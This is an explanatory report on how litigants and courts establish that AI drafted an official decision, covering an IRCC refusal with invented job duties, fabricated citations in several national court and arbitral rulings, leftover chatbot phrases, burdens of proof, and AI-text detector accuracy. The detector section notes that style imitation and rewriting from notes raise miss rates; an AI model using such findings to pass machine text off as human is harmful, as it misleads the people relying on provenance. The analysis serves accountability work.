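# Proving that AI drafted an official decision: watermarks, logs, disclosure and the burden of proof

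## What has to be proved about an AI-drafted decision

An official decision is a ruling, refusal, order or report by which a public body or court affects a person's rights or interests. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, officials and some judges have begun to prepare such decisions with language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The term AI involvement covers anything from correcting an official's grammar to writing the whole ruling.

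People who want to know whether an AI model contributed to a decision about them need to know who or what wrote the text, with which tools, and who changed it afterwards. The finished document seldom shows this, and the authority keeps the records that would, so a dispute about an AI-drafted decision usually begins as a dispute about evidence.

### One refusal letter

In February 2026 Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who was then a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University. IRCC refused her on the grounds that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. But its letter listed the duties of an electrical technician: wiring control circuits, building robot panels and troubleshooting. She had never done such work or described it in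 her application. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a lawyer's advice column, retells the case from the Toronto Star's reporting.

The letter also carried a disclaimer, apparently the first in a Canadian immigration refusal, that the department had used generative AI. According to the Star, quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the department added that an officer had verified all the generated content and that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision. Adé's lawyer asked how any human could have read that job description and thought it matched his client. He requested reconsideration, and IRCC reopened the file.

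Few people who suspect that a chatbot drafted their decision have a disclaimer to rely on. *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026) describes an earlier applicant, the litigant in *Ocran*, whose only evidence was the wording of her refusal. She argued that the department's reasons for refusing her a study permit were contradictory and peculiar, even inhuman. Without the disclaimer, Adé would have been in much the same position, and wording can mislead. An officer who pasted a paragraph from a technician's file into hers would have produced the same letter. *Ocran* was already before the courts in 2021, when ChatGPT did not yet exist. Officers were then using Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that displays application data and, as Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains, offers them ready-made reasons for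 refusal that they can adapt. Such reasons can sound mechanical even when no language model was used.

### Use, extent and lawfulness

A person holding such a letter faces three questions: whether anyone used AI, how much it contributed, and whether that makes the decision unlawful.

In Adé's case the disclaimer establishes that someone used generative AI, but not how much the model contributed. The invented duties are a reason to doubt the assurance that an officer checked the content, but they do not show what the officer asked the model to do. A court could find the refusal unlawful without deciding how much the model contributed or whether an officer checked the content, since, as Powell notes, a judge can set aside a refusal that rests on facts absent from the file.

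Canadian judges have treated the lawfulness of a decision as separate from the tools used to make it, mostly in cases about Chinook. In the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur argued that AI had helped to refuse his work permit. Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. He held that the decision must be judged on whether it is reasonable, with or without AI, and that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance". Karas and Asadi (2026) point out in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, though, that the department maintains Chinook uses no AI for decision-making at all. The court could accept the applicant's claim about AI because it did not affect the outcome.

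Karas and Asadi conclude from these cases that a challenger must connect the tool to a concrete error, such as a failure to consider important evidence. An error can also be enough without a link to the tool. In *Mehrara* (2024), the Federal Court set aside a study permit refusal because the officer's reasons did not answer the applicants' detailed evidence, although it found no sufficient link between that failure and Chinook. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, November 2026) reports another Federal Court ruling, in which the judge said that a citation error undermined the decision. That objection holds whether a person or a program invented the citation.

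So someone with Adé's letter may win by pointing to its error, without proving anything about AI. Someone whose refusal is fluent and accurate has no such error to point to, and their whole case may depend on how much AI was involved.

### A ladder of involvement

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) lists uses that range from copyediting the decision-maker's own text to summarising medical charts and drafting legal correspondence. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) ranks arrangements between humans and AI in ten levels, according to which of them holds the right to decide. With an official decision, though, the officer always holds that right on paper and the dispute is about what happened in practice, so it is more useful to rank the tasks given to the AI.

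| Rung | What the model does | Evidence that would point to this rung |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and translation | Corrects or translates words the official wrote | An earlier version in the official's own words |
| Search | Finds policies, precedents or country information | A record of the queries and results |
| Summary of the file | Condenses documents that the official may then not read in full | The stored summary, set beside the original documents |
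| First draft of the reasons | Writes the explanation for a result the official has chosen | A prompt that contains the result, and the draft that came back |
| Choice of outcome | Proposes to grant or refuse, usually with reasons attached | A prompt that leaves the result open, and no earlier sign of the official's view |

The finished text is poor evidence for telling the higher levels of AI involvement apart. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gives the example of a building permit. The authority feeds the applicant's documents into a system built on a language model, which drafts a complete decision with an explanation. An official then checks the draft and issues it, alters it or writes something quite different. Depending on the prompt, the model could either put into words a result that a separate component has already determined, or write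 freely and determine the result in the process. The applicant could receive the same letter in both cases.

A high rung does not prove a large influence, either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI advice to judges and concluded that it has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges can weigh advice, whereas a draft may arrive ready for signature, so the finding applies only partly to refusal letters. A model on the middle rung can also have a large influence. If a model only summarised Adé's file but got her duties wrong, and the officer relied on the summary, the model in effect settled her case.

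Timing can help to show how much a human did. The immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo told Daily Hive, a Canadian news site, about refusal reasons that had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. Such evidence needs a sound factual basis, however. In *Mehrara*, the judge dismissed the applicants' estimate of how little time the officer could have spent on their file as resting on untested assumptions.

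The department's statements show why it matters how far AI was involved. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, IRCC's 2025 briefing note for ministers, ruled out generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". Its first AI strategy, as CIC News reported in *Canada's immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy* (2026), said that its tools "do not refuse or recommend refusing any applications". That same month, the department sent Adé a letter disclosing the use of generative AI. Later in 2026 it told New Canadian Media, for *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. These positions are consistent only if summarising a file or drafting text for it is not part of deciding, which is hard to maintain when a refusal was based on the wrong job duties.

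### Who holds the evidence

If IRCC kept the records, it could find out what happened to Adé's file by looking up who used the model, what they typed and what came back. Adé had only a letter, but applicants now receive somewhat more. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025), the department has sent the officer's decision note with most temporary resident refusals since July 2025 and with most permanent residence refusals since 26 May 2026. It may remove sensitive parts, although the Federal Court can request the complete reasons if the applicant seeks judicial review. The note is meant to explain why the officer refused, not how the officer produced the explanation.

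Lawyers who regularly read these files cannot always tell whether software played a role in a decision. Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media that the records open to applicants contain no simple notation of whether automated triage, the sorting of applications by software before an officer opens them, was involved. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed has seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a University of Toronto study, compared the department's published assessment of its visa triage system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. It found an "epistemic asymmetry" in which the department describes its safeguards in official documents, while applicants try to work out why they were refused from one another's experience.

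Litigation gives applicants little information about the technology. In *Haghshenas* the Federal Court held that the department need not send its working file with a refusal, and that an applicant who wants the file must ask for it. The applicants in *Mehrara* asked for the officer's working notes, the risk indicators and the underlying spreadsheet. Justice Battista held that the department did not have to produce any of them, because the issue was whether the reasons addressed the evidence. Administrative Law Matters, a legal blog, sums up what an applicant may learn about the technology as "not much at all", and ties the result to deliberative secrecy, which protects a decision-maker's reasoning process, notes and drafts from inquiry by the parties. An applicant therefore needs some sign of improper use in the reasons before a court will order more disclosure, but that sign may never appear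 without disclosure.

The authority's advantage in knowing how a decision was made belongs to the institution more than to the person who signs it. In *Mehrara*, for example, the officer testified that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were.

### Burdens and the standard of proof

Anyone who challenges such a letter in court has to meet two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the court to consider a question at all. An applicant meets it if she files the letter alongside her real job description and points to the disclaimer, but not if she says only that the letter sounds like ChatGPT. Many Canadian challenges have failed at about this stage. One applicant argued that Chinook had made the decision before the officer opened the file, and the Federal Court replied that the observation "invites speculation". In another case, described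 by the legal publisher Mondaq, the challenge failed because it rested on conjecture rather than "clear evidence".

The party who bears the burden of persuasion must convince the court, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose Adé's letter had carried no disclaimer, an expert had testified that a model wrote it, and the officer had sworn that she typed it herself. A judge who found the expert and the officer equally credible would have to hold that Adé had not proved AI use.

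The standard of proof is how convinced the judge must be. In ordinary civil cases it is the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The fact must be more likely than not. A judge who saw a 55 per cent chance that a model supplied the wiring duties, and a 45 per cent chance that an officer pasted them from another file, would find that the model supplied them. At 50 per cent each, the claim would fail. Demands for "clear evidence" do not raise the standard. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *F.H. v McDougall* (2008) that there is only one civil standard, though the evidence must be clear and cogent enough to meet it.

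The balance of probabilities applies to facts, such as whether an officer used a model and for which task. Whether those facts make a decision unlawful is a legal judgement. In Canadian judicial review, the challenger has to show that the decision is unreasonable. Courts also assume that officials acted properly until someone shows otherwise, and this presumption of regularity favours the authority.

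### Officials, judges and arbitrators

How someone can prove that AI drafted a decision depends on who signed it. Adé's letter came from an agency official, and officials are the easiest of the three kinds of author to investigate. Applicants can ask for the file, use access-to-information laws and seek judicial review, and the official may have to give sworn evidence. In *Mehrara*, lawyers cross-examined the visa officer.

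A judge is much better protected. In common-law countries a judge accounts for a ruling through its reasons, the parties cannot ordinarily question the judge about how those reasons were produced, and access-to-information laws commonly exclude judicial work. The usual remedy is an appeal, in which a higher court looks for errors in the ruling. Proof of AI involvement therefore has to come mainly from the text of the ruling or from the judge's own disclosure. Pesch cites a Colombian judge who volunteered in 2023 that he had used ChatGPT in a ruling.

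The parties to a dispute can appoint and pay a private arbitrator to settle it in place of a court. Arbitrators' awards are not official decisions in the strict sense, but courts enforce them much as they enforce judgments. Access-to-information laws do not cover arbitrators, the proceedings are usually confidential, and courts will set an award aside only on narrow grounds, which in most countries do not include an ordinary mistake of fact. Unlike visa applicants, however, the parties can agree on rules about AI before they appoint anyone, so they have something definite to prove if the arbitrator breaks those rules.

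### Provenance when the text is correct

Even if Adé's letter had described her work accurately and refused her on a plausible ground, she might still have had reason to ask who wrote it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice read this broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, holding that an automated score can itself count as the decision if whoever acts on it draws strongly on it. Under that reading, an official's signature does not settle whether the decision was automated, and the official's real contribution must be proved. Common-law systems have a related rule that an officer who holds a statutory power must exercise it personally and may not treat someone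 else's view as binding. The applicants in *Mehrara* made an argument of this type against Chinook, and the judge called it speculative.

A letter may also be accurate in everything it mentions and still rest on a mistaken summary. Adé could object to the wiring duties because the officer repeated them to her. Asylum claimants in Britain can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't tell them about the AI summary that the caseworker reads or let them see it, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* and Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026).

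Authorities must give reasons so that people can understand and challenge a decision and courts can review it. Pesch argues that model-written reasons can satisfy this duty in some circumstances, and stresses human oversight. But where one component picks the result and a model then writes the explanation, the explanation may be legally sound without being the actual reason for the decision. A court trying to follow the decision-maker's reasoning would then be reviewing an argument that nobody relied on when the decision was made.

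Provenance also matters for equal treatment, which forbids authorities from treating similar cases differently without an objective justification. A language model's output can vary between runs, and how much it varies depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Two applicants with matching files could receive different drafts, or one could receive a model's draft and the other an officer's own work. Neither applicant could tell this from their own letter, and only the authority has both files.

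## Traces left in the text: invented citations and leftover prompts

Authorities usually hold the records of how they wrote a decision, but an official or judge who uses a chatbot carelessly can leave evidence in the decision itself. Sometimes they copy part of the conversation along with the answer. More often the decision contains a hallucinated citation, a reference to a case, document or quotation that a language model invented.

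Models can invent references because they write them by prediction, as they do the rest of their text. A legal citation has a regular form, with party names, a year, a volume and an abbreviation for the court, and a model can fill in that form even when no such case exists. The invented citation looks genuine, but looking it up will show that the case doesn't exist.

### The leftover sentence in the Payalef judgment

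On 4 June 2025 Judge Carlos Rogelio Richeri, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced Raúl Amelio Payalef to two and a half years in prison for robbery. His written judgment included the words "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". Three judges of the criminal court in Esquel noticed the phrase when they reviewed the conviction, and annulled both the judgment and the trial. According to *Justice overturned* (2025), from the Argentine legal publisher Errepar, they held that the phrase objectively demonstrated the use of a generative AI assistant. That finding is hard to fault, since a judge drafting his own text would have no reason to write that a passage was ready to paste.

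The phrase is weaker evidence of how much the assistant contributed. The word "re-edited" implies that an earlier version existed, and the AI-assisted passage dealt with whether two essential pieces of evidence were valid. The assistant may only have tidied a version Richeri wrote himself, or it may have written that version too and so decided a central question in the trial. The reviewing judges could not tell, because Richeri had left no record of using the tool or of what he asked it. According to Perfil's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they counted the missing record against the judgment because nobody could trace the judge's reasoning without it, so the ruling might amount to one without reasons.

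They ordered a new trial before a different judge and asked the province's Superior Court of Justice to investigate. They warned that Richeri may also have breached confidentiality by giving the assistant the names of parties, witnesses and experts.

*La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a Quebec judge had issued a ruling with fake case law, and the province's courts responded with guidelines. Judges may use AI to rephrase text they have already written, but not to draft their reasons, as the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. A leftover phrase like Richeri's could come from either use, so it would not by itself show that a judge had broken the rules.

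### Markers, tags and surviving prompts

Other traces of chatbot use are easier to miss. When a chatbot searches the web, its raw output contains short codes that the chat window turns into clickable references. If someone pastes the output elsewhere, the codes can appear as stray characters. In May 2025 the Washington Post found codes specific to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the references of a US government report on children's health by the Make America Healthy Again Commission. Reporters also found that some of the studies cited in the report did not exist.

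Some chatbots add a tag to the end of a web address so that the linked site can see where a visitor came from. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found a link with a tag naming ChatGPT in a European Commission reply to a request for documents, and in 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman about the reply.

A tag like this is good evidence that someone got the link from ChatGPT but poor evidence of who wrote the sentence around it, because an official who used the chatbot as a search engine but wrote every word personally would leave the same tag. A reference code in a footnote has the same limitation, while one in the middle of a paragraph suggests that someone pasted in the paragraph. Phrases in the assistant's own voice are even stronger evidence, and the Payalef judgment is the best-documented example from a court.

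A surviving prompt is the most informative trace, because it records what the user wanted. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarising the Guardian, describes an example from a witness's statement rather than an official decision. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in a grievous bodily harm case and asked it for a victim personal statement "to achieve the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, but it dismissed the offender's application to challenge his four-year sentence.

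### Invented authorities in an arbitral award

In April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026 QCCS 1360), the Quebec Superior Court inferred AI use from false citations in an arbitration award that contained no leftover phrase from an AI tool. A residential care provider had claimed CAD 1,225,000 from a public health authority. The sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline for raising the dispute. The provider and its association then asked the court to annul the award, pointing to signs that a generative AI tool had drafted it.

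Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* lists the faulty citations. Nobody could locate a scholarly article that Jeanniot attributed to Professor Frédéric Bachand. Three court decisions did not exist, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that an arbitral award he cited was fictitious. Gowling WLG, another law firm, reports that he also cited a real labour tribunal decision that did not support his point. The annulled award's legal analysis cited no other authorities.

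Justice Sheehan found on the balance of probabilities that the arbitrator had improperly delegated his authority to AI. The applicants did not need an expert witness because, in the court's view, invented authorities may be sufficient evidence on their own. The court annulled the award, with costs, and gave the parties 60 days to appoint a new arbitrator.

Jeanniot gave a different account to *Global Arbitration Review*. He said that he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. According to Gowling WLG, it mattered to the court that all of the cited authorities were false or irrelevant. But this does not settle how much he used AI, because every authority would come from the tool whether it wrote the whole analysis or only added citations to reasons he had drafted himself. The citations are therefore much stronger evidence that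 he used AI than that he delegated the reasoning.

The court also said that a judge deciding whether to annul an award over AI use has to weigh the nature of the failing and its effect on the integrity of the process and on the award. A reasoned award may stand if AI use was "minimal or peripheral". According to Gowling WLG, a court may also acknowledge a procedural defect but keep the award if the defect could not reasonably have affected the outcome.

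The test is hard to apply. The court, like Jeanniot, considered the 90-day clause valid, so Santé Québec could argue that the invented authorities had changed nothing. The court still annulled the award, holding that parties are entitled to the reasons of the arbitrator they chose. A challenge in London might end differently, because English law requires the challenger to show "substantial injustice". Mayer Brown's lawyers think a challenge could fail if the result would have been the same without the fabricated citations.

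### A non-existent case in a Johannesburg judgment

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), the High Court of South Africa stopped short of the finding that the Quebec court made. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting (temporary) judge ordered that they stay, and in a further judgment made the order effective during the father's appeal. Shortly before the appeal court heard the case, the father's lawyers submitted a list of 11 discrepancies in the further judgment's references. The appeal court's table of the discrepancies has 12 rows.

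The worst citation was "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", a nonexistent case that the acting judge cited in five paragraphs. According to the news service Legalbrief, he relied on it to find that emotional and developmental damage to children is irreparable. The father's lawyers looked it up because a car manufacturer seemed an unlikely party to such a case, and found only a tax dispute involving Volkswagen.

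A court researcher and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates both confirmed the errors, and the mother's lawyers agreed with the list. The appeal court also had to consider whether the errors came from the mother's junior counsel, which would have cleared the acting judge of using AI. He had recorded in places that she supplied the references, but both sides accepted that she had not given him any of the incorrect ones.

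Justice Ingrid Opperman wrote that AI was the "most plausible explanation", certainly for Lubbe, but she did not find that the acting judge had used it. As City Lawyer notes, he had not had an opportunity to respond, and she thought it would be improper to discuss the errors with him privately. If she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she "would not have hesitated" to find a breach of the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing. Her two colleagues did not think it necessary to discuss AI.

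All three judges dismissed the father's appeal because they considered the order itself correct, and counsel for both sides accepted that the errors did not make it void. The only consequence for the acting judge was a referral. The lawyer Dario Milo (2026) reports in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that Opperman said her judgment would go to the Legal Practice Council, which can investigate the acting judge for professional misconduct.

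### The Andhra Pradesh property ruling

In one Indian case the judge admitted using AI, so the courts only had to decide the consequences. In August 2025 a junior civil judge in Vijayawada rejected objections to a court-appointed commissioner's report on a disputed property, citing four earlier judgments that did not exist. The objecting parties raised this in the Andhra Pradesh High Court, which asked the judge for an explanation. The judge replied that this was their first time using an AI tool and that the citations had seemed genuine.

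The High Court let the order stand in January 2026, reasoning that the judge had applied correct legal principles and that false citations did not invalidate an otherwise correct order. In February, on the same facts, the Supreme Court of India declared in *Gummadi Usha Rani v Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* that a decision based on fake judgments was misconduct and not merely an error in decision-making. It told the trial court not to proceed on the commissioner's report while the case was pending.

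The High Court considered whether the result was legally sound, while the Supreme Court focused on how judges are supposed to reach their decisions. Proof of AI use matters much more under the Supreme Court's approach.

### The country note that nobody could find

The British case from July 2026 is the closest to an ordinary refusal letter, but it has the least public evidence. Everything known about the ruling comes from a Guardian report, which the legal news site The Law Platform relays. In early September, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), still listed the Guardian's report under "Judgment not located".

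According to the press accounts, a Moroccan woman sought asylum with her child after a forced child marriage, rape and years of violence. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, refused her asylum, relying on a Country Policy and Information Note dated July 2021 for its claim that Morocco offered women like her enough protection. These notes summarise conditions in a country for caseworkers. The judge in the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, could not find the note in public records, and the Home Office's own country policy team could not confirm that it existed. The judge concluded that it had apparently never existed.

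He wrote that the references "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", and that if AI had invented them it was an extremely serious failing. He did not find as a fact that anyone had used AI. The Home Office did not address the point when journalists asked.

The department later produced an unpublished internal note on Morocco that it had not disclosed in the proceedings. This gives some support to the explanation that a caseworker had a real document in mind and gave it the wrong title. But the note contained no general finding that women at risk of forced marriage or abuse at home would be safe in Morocco, so the caseworker would have had to get both its title and its conclusion wrong.

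Home Office caseworkers have tools that could make such a mistake. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) describes a chat interface, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that caseworkers use to search country policy documents. It generates new text instead of only retrieving passages. The Home Office finished rolling it out in July 2025. Whether it could have played a part in this refusal depends on when the caseworker wrote the letter and what the system's records contain. The woman's appeal was still pending when the Guardian reported the ruling.

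### False citations without AI

People misremembered names, copied the wrong reference number and forgot to check citations long before chatbots. Several of the discrepancies in *FJL v TGO* look like errors of this kind. In one place the acting judge gave the wrong citation in the text and the right one in the footnote. In another he quoted a passage without noting that the court he cited was itself quoting an earlier case. Opperman tied her inference about AI most firmly to Lubbe, the cited case that did not exist.

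An invented citation cannot always be traced to its source. In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer had cited two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. She admitted that she had not checked them sufficiently and could not explain how they got there, but stated that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court did not determine where the citations came from. A public tracker of AI failures still listed generative AI as the system responsible, although the tracker's rules exclude judgments that leave the origin open.

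Her denial covers only the writing. Many people now see AI-generated answers in ordinary search results, and someone who copies a case name from one may not think of it as using AI. The Guardian suggested that this was how Ravinder Dhillon, a senior prosecutor in England, came to cite a non-existent case to the High Court. A guest post, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), quotes the newspaper's report that two judges called her own explanation "unsatisfactory".

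Denials can also be false. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal before the Nebraska Supreme Court earlier in 2026, the opposing party blamed AI for numerous non-existent or inaccurate citations. According to Divorce.law, the lawyer at first denied using AI and later admitted in an affidavit that a tool had drafted the brief. The person who signs may also not know that AI was used, as when staff used it on faulty orders issued by the US federal judges Henry Wingate and Julien Neals. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* alludes to both rulings.

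False citations can also spread from one document to another. Matthew Lee quotes a British judge who left the names of suspected fake cases out of a decision, for fear that a language model would collect them from the tribunal's website and cite them again. A person could copy them from there too. An official who copies an invented case from a party's submissions has failed to check it, but has not used AI. Anyone who wants to show that an official used AI should therefore establish, as the Johannesburg lawyers did, that the reference did not come from the parties.

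### Remedies that do not depend on the cause

Courts often do not need to settle where an error came from. In *State v. Smith* the Nebraska Supreme Court struck the false citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. In *Prososki* the court struck the whole brief and dismissed the appeal, though it called the brief only "potentially AI-generated", according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). The court held that the lawyer's duties were the same "whether through generative AI or not", according to Legal AI Governance's summary of the ruling, *Prososki v. Regan*.

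Those cases concern lawyers' briefs, but the same reasoning applies to official decisions, such as the Canadian refugee ruling with the phantom citation. In the Moroccan case, the judge compared relying on a document that never existed to relying on "bogus evidence", and considered it a serious procedural irregularity. That objection would be equally strong if a human caseworker had made the document up.

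An error alone is not always a ground for a remedy. In *ARIHQ* the court held that an arbitrator's error of law does not justify annulment, and so rejected the argument that the award was contrary to public policy. The applicants won only because they persuaded the court that the arbitrator had handed part of his task to AI. The judges in *Payalef* likewise relied on the use of AI and the lack of any record of it, without finding that the passage in point IV was wrong. In both cases the remedy depended on proof of AI use, which the text of the decision happened to supply.

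### The cases that nobody finds

The judges in Payalef acknowledged that they would never have discovered Richeri's use of AI without the leftover sentence. If he had deleted it, the judgment would presumably have gone through review as his own work. The Lubbe citation came to light partly because a car manufacturer looked out of place in a dispute about schooling. An invented case named after two parents might have gone unnoticed.

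A trace becomes a known case only if the user leaves it in, someone with the time and means checks, and a court writes about it in a published ruling. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases from 2026 in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. But most refusal letters never reach a judge, and applicants without lawyers are less likely to know how to look up a policy note or law report.

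The trackers have similar limits. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. The researcher Damien Charlotin's worldwide database also includes some decisions with unconfirmed allegations of AI use. Lee knew of two or three UK cases in February 2025 and had 100 entries by late October 2026. People representing themselves account for 64 per cent of Lee's entries, and lawyers for 18 per cent. Judges and opposing lawyers have every reason to check a litigant's citations, but few people check the judge's, so these shares are weak evidence of how often officials make the same mistake.

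The discovered cases over-represent careless users, because an official who asks a model for a full draft and then checks each reference, or who uses it only to summarise the file, leaves nothing to find. These cases therefore cannot show how common AI drafting is or how often it goes wrong.

The absence of visible traces is almost no evidence that a person wrote a decision. Suppose that officials used AI for 400 out of 1,000 decisions, and that 8 of those 400 contain a visible trace, while none of the other 600 do. Before reading a decision, someone who knew these figures would put the chance of AI involvement at 40 per cent. If the decision had no trace, the chance would fall only to 39.5 per cent, because 392 of the 992 decisions without a trace involved AI.

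## AI-text detectors and the single document

Most decisions that officials draft with AI will contain no invented case or leftover prompt. The person affected can still run the text through a detector, a program that estimates from wording alone whether a machine generated it. The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on English texts of several hundred words written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Many official decisions are harder to classify because they are short, follow a template, or mix an official's words with a model's.

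### Detectors that measure predictability

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. A detector can run an existing text through a model and record how probable each word was where it appears. After "We regret to inform", for instance, "you" is almost certain and "table" almost impossible.

The usual summary of these probabilities is called perplexity. For a text of N words, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word:

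perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

The perplexity would be 4 if every word had a probability of one in four, and 50 if every word had a probability of one in fifty. Models mostly choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies across the text, because people tend to mix routine sentences with unusual ones.

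A text on an unusual subject will have high perplexity whoever wrote it. Binoculars, an open-source detector, corrects for this by comparing how surprising the text is with how surprising a second model's predictions are at the same points. Whichever measure a detector uses, someone must choose a threshold, for example by scoring a large set of human texts and setting the cut-off so that it flags only 1 per cent of them.

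But people write predictable prose too. A visa officer who types "I am not satisfied that you will leave Canada at the end of your ..." in one refusal after another produces text that a language model could have predicted.

### Detectors trained on examples

A classifier learns the difference between human and machine writing from labelled examples. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT, and had 23 versions of language models rewrite each one. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on pairs consisting of an original labelled human and a rewrite labelled AI. Because both texts in a pair cover the same research, the classifier has to learn differences in wording rather than topic. They used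 30,925 other human abstracts to set the threshold at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

Pangram, the commercial detector that has done best in most independent tests, is also a trained classifier. Its developers repeatedly collect human texts that it wrongly flags and add them to its training data. It divides a long document into windows, classifies each, and reports how much of the document it flagged.

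Classifiers can miss text from models that were not in their training data. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors caught almost every rewrite by a version they had trained on. When they had trained only on the same company's earlier versions, they caught 26.6 per cent of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8 per cent of those by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in 2026. Running all 23 detectors together closed most of the gaps but also flagged about one in eight human-written abstracts.

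### Accuracy in controlled tests

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need texts whose origin they know. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews, and had four models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages by 99 published authors. It also made the task harder by showing a model five passages by an author and asking it to imitate the author's style. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, used reviews of scientific papers from 2017 or earlier. Nakajima and Mizuno sent their abstracts to Pangram.

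| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, at a threshold of 0.5 | Pangram 0%, Originality.ai 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% | Pangram 1–3%, GPTZero 0.3–3%, Originality.ai 3–37%, depending on the model |
| Epoch AI | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% | Simple prompt: 0–1%. Imitated style: Pangram 10%, GPTZero 11%, Originality.ai 18% |
| Saha and colleagues | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 1% | Pangram 1.7%, GPTZero 4.2% |
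| Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram only | 0.02% (1 of 5,000) | 6.5–79.8%, depending on the model |

False positives are consistently rare, at least for Pangram and GPTZero, but miss rates vary enormously. The highest miss rates come from conditions that resemble office work. Nakajima and Mizuno had each model reduce an abstract to key points and then write it out again, much as an officer might give a chatbot notes and ask for a letter. Epoch AI asked for an imitation, which is roughly what an officer does by pasting in the department's earlier letters as examples. So a verdict of "AI" from a good detector is considerable evidence that a model supplied some of the wording, but a verdict of "human" is only weak evidence that none of it came from a model. The weight a court should give a flag also depends on how common AI drafting is among such decisions.

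Free tools can be much worse. In Jabarian and Imas's test, an open-source RoBERTa detector flagged 95 per cent of the human-written passages as AI-generated at a threshold of 0.5.

Detectors are less reliable on short passages because each word carries only a little evidence about its author. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5 per cent of human texts, depending on the genre. Pangram missed 22 per cent of short news items by Claude Opus 4, the worst category, and GPTZero missed 44 per cent, though the sample was very small. Originality.ai returned an error for some of these passages. The sentences in a refusal letter that deal with the applicant's own evidence may also total fewer than 50 words.

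A long judgment provides more evidence, since a detector can classify many windows of text separately. But Saha and colleagues warn against assuming that errors in different windows are independent. If a judge's writing style misleads a detector on one page, it may do so on every page.

### Experienced readers

People who know machine writing well can also spot it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed readers 300 English articles, half of them AI-generated. Four readers who did not use language models for writing flagged 57 per cent of the AI articles in their batch and about half of the human ones. This is close to guessing, yet they were confident in their answers. The majority vote of five readers who often wrote or edited with AI was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

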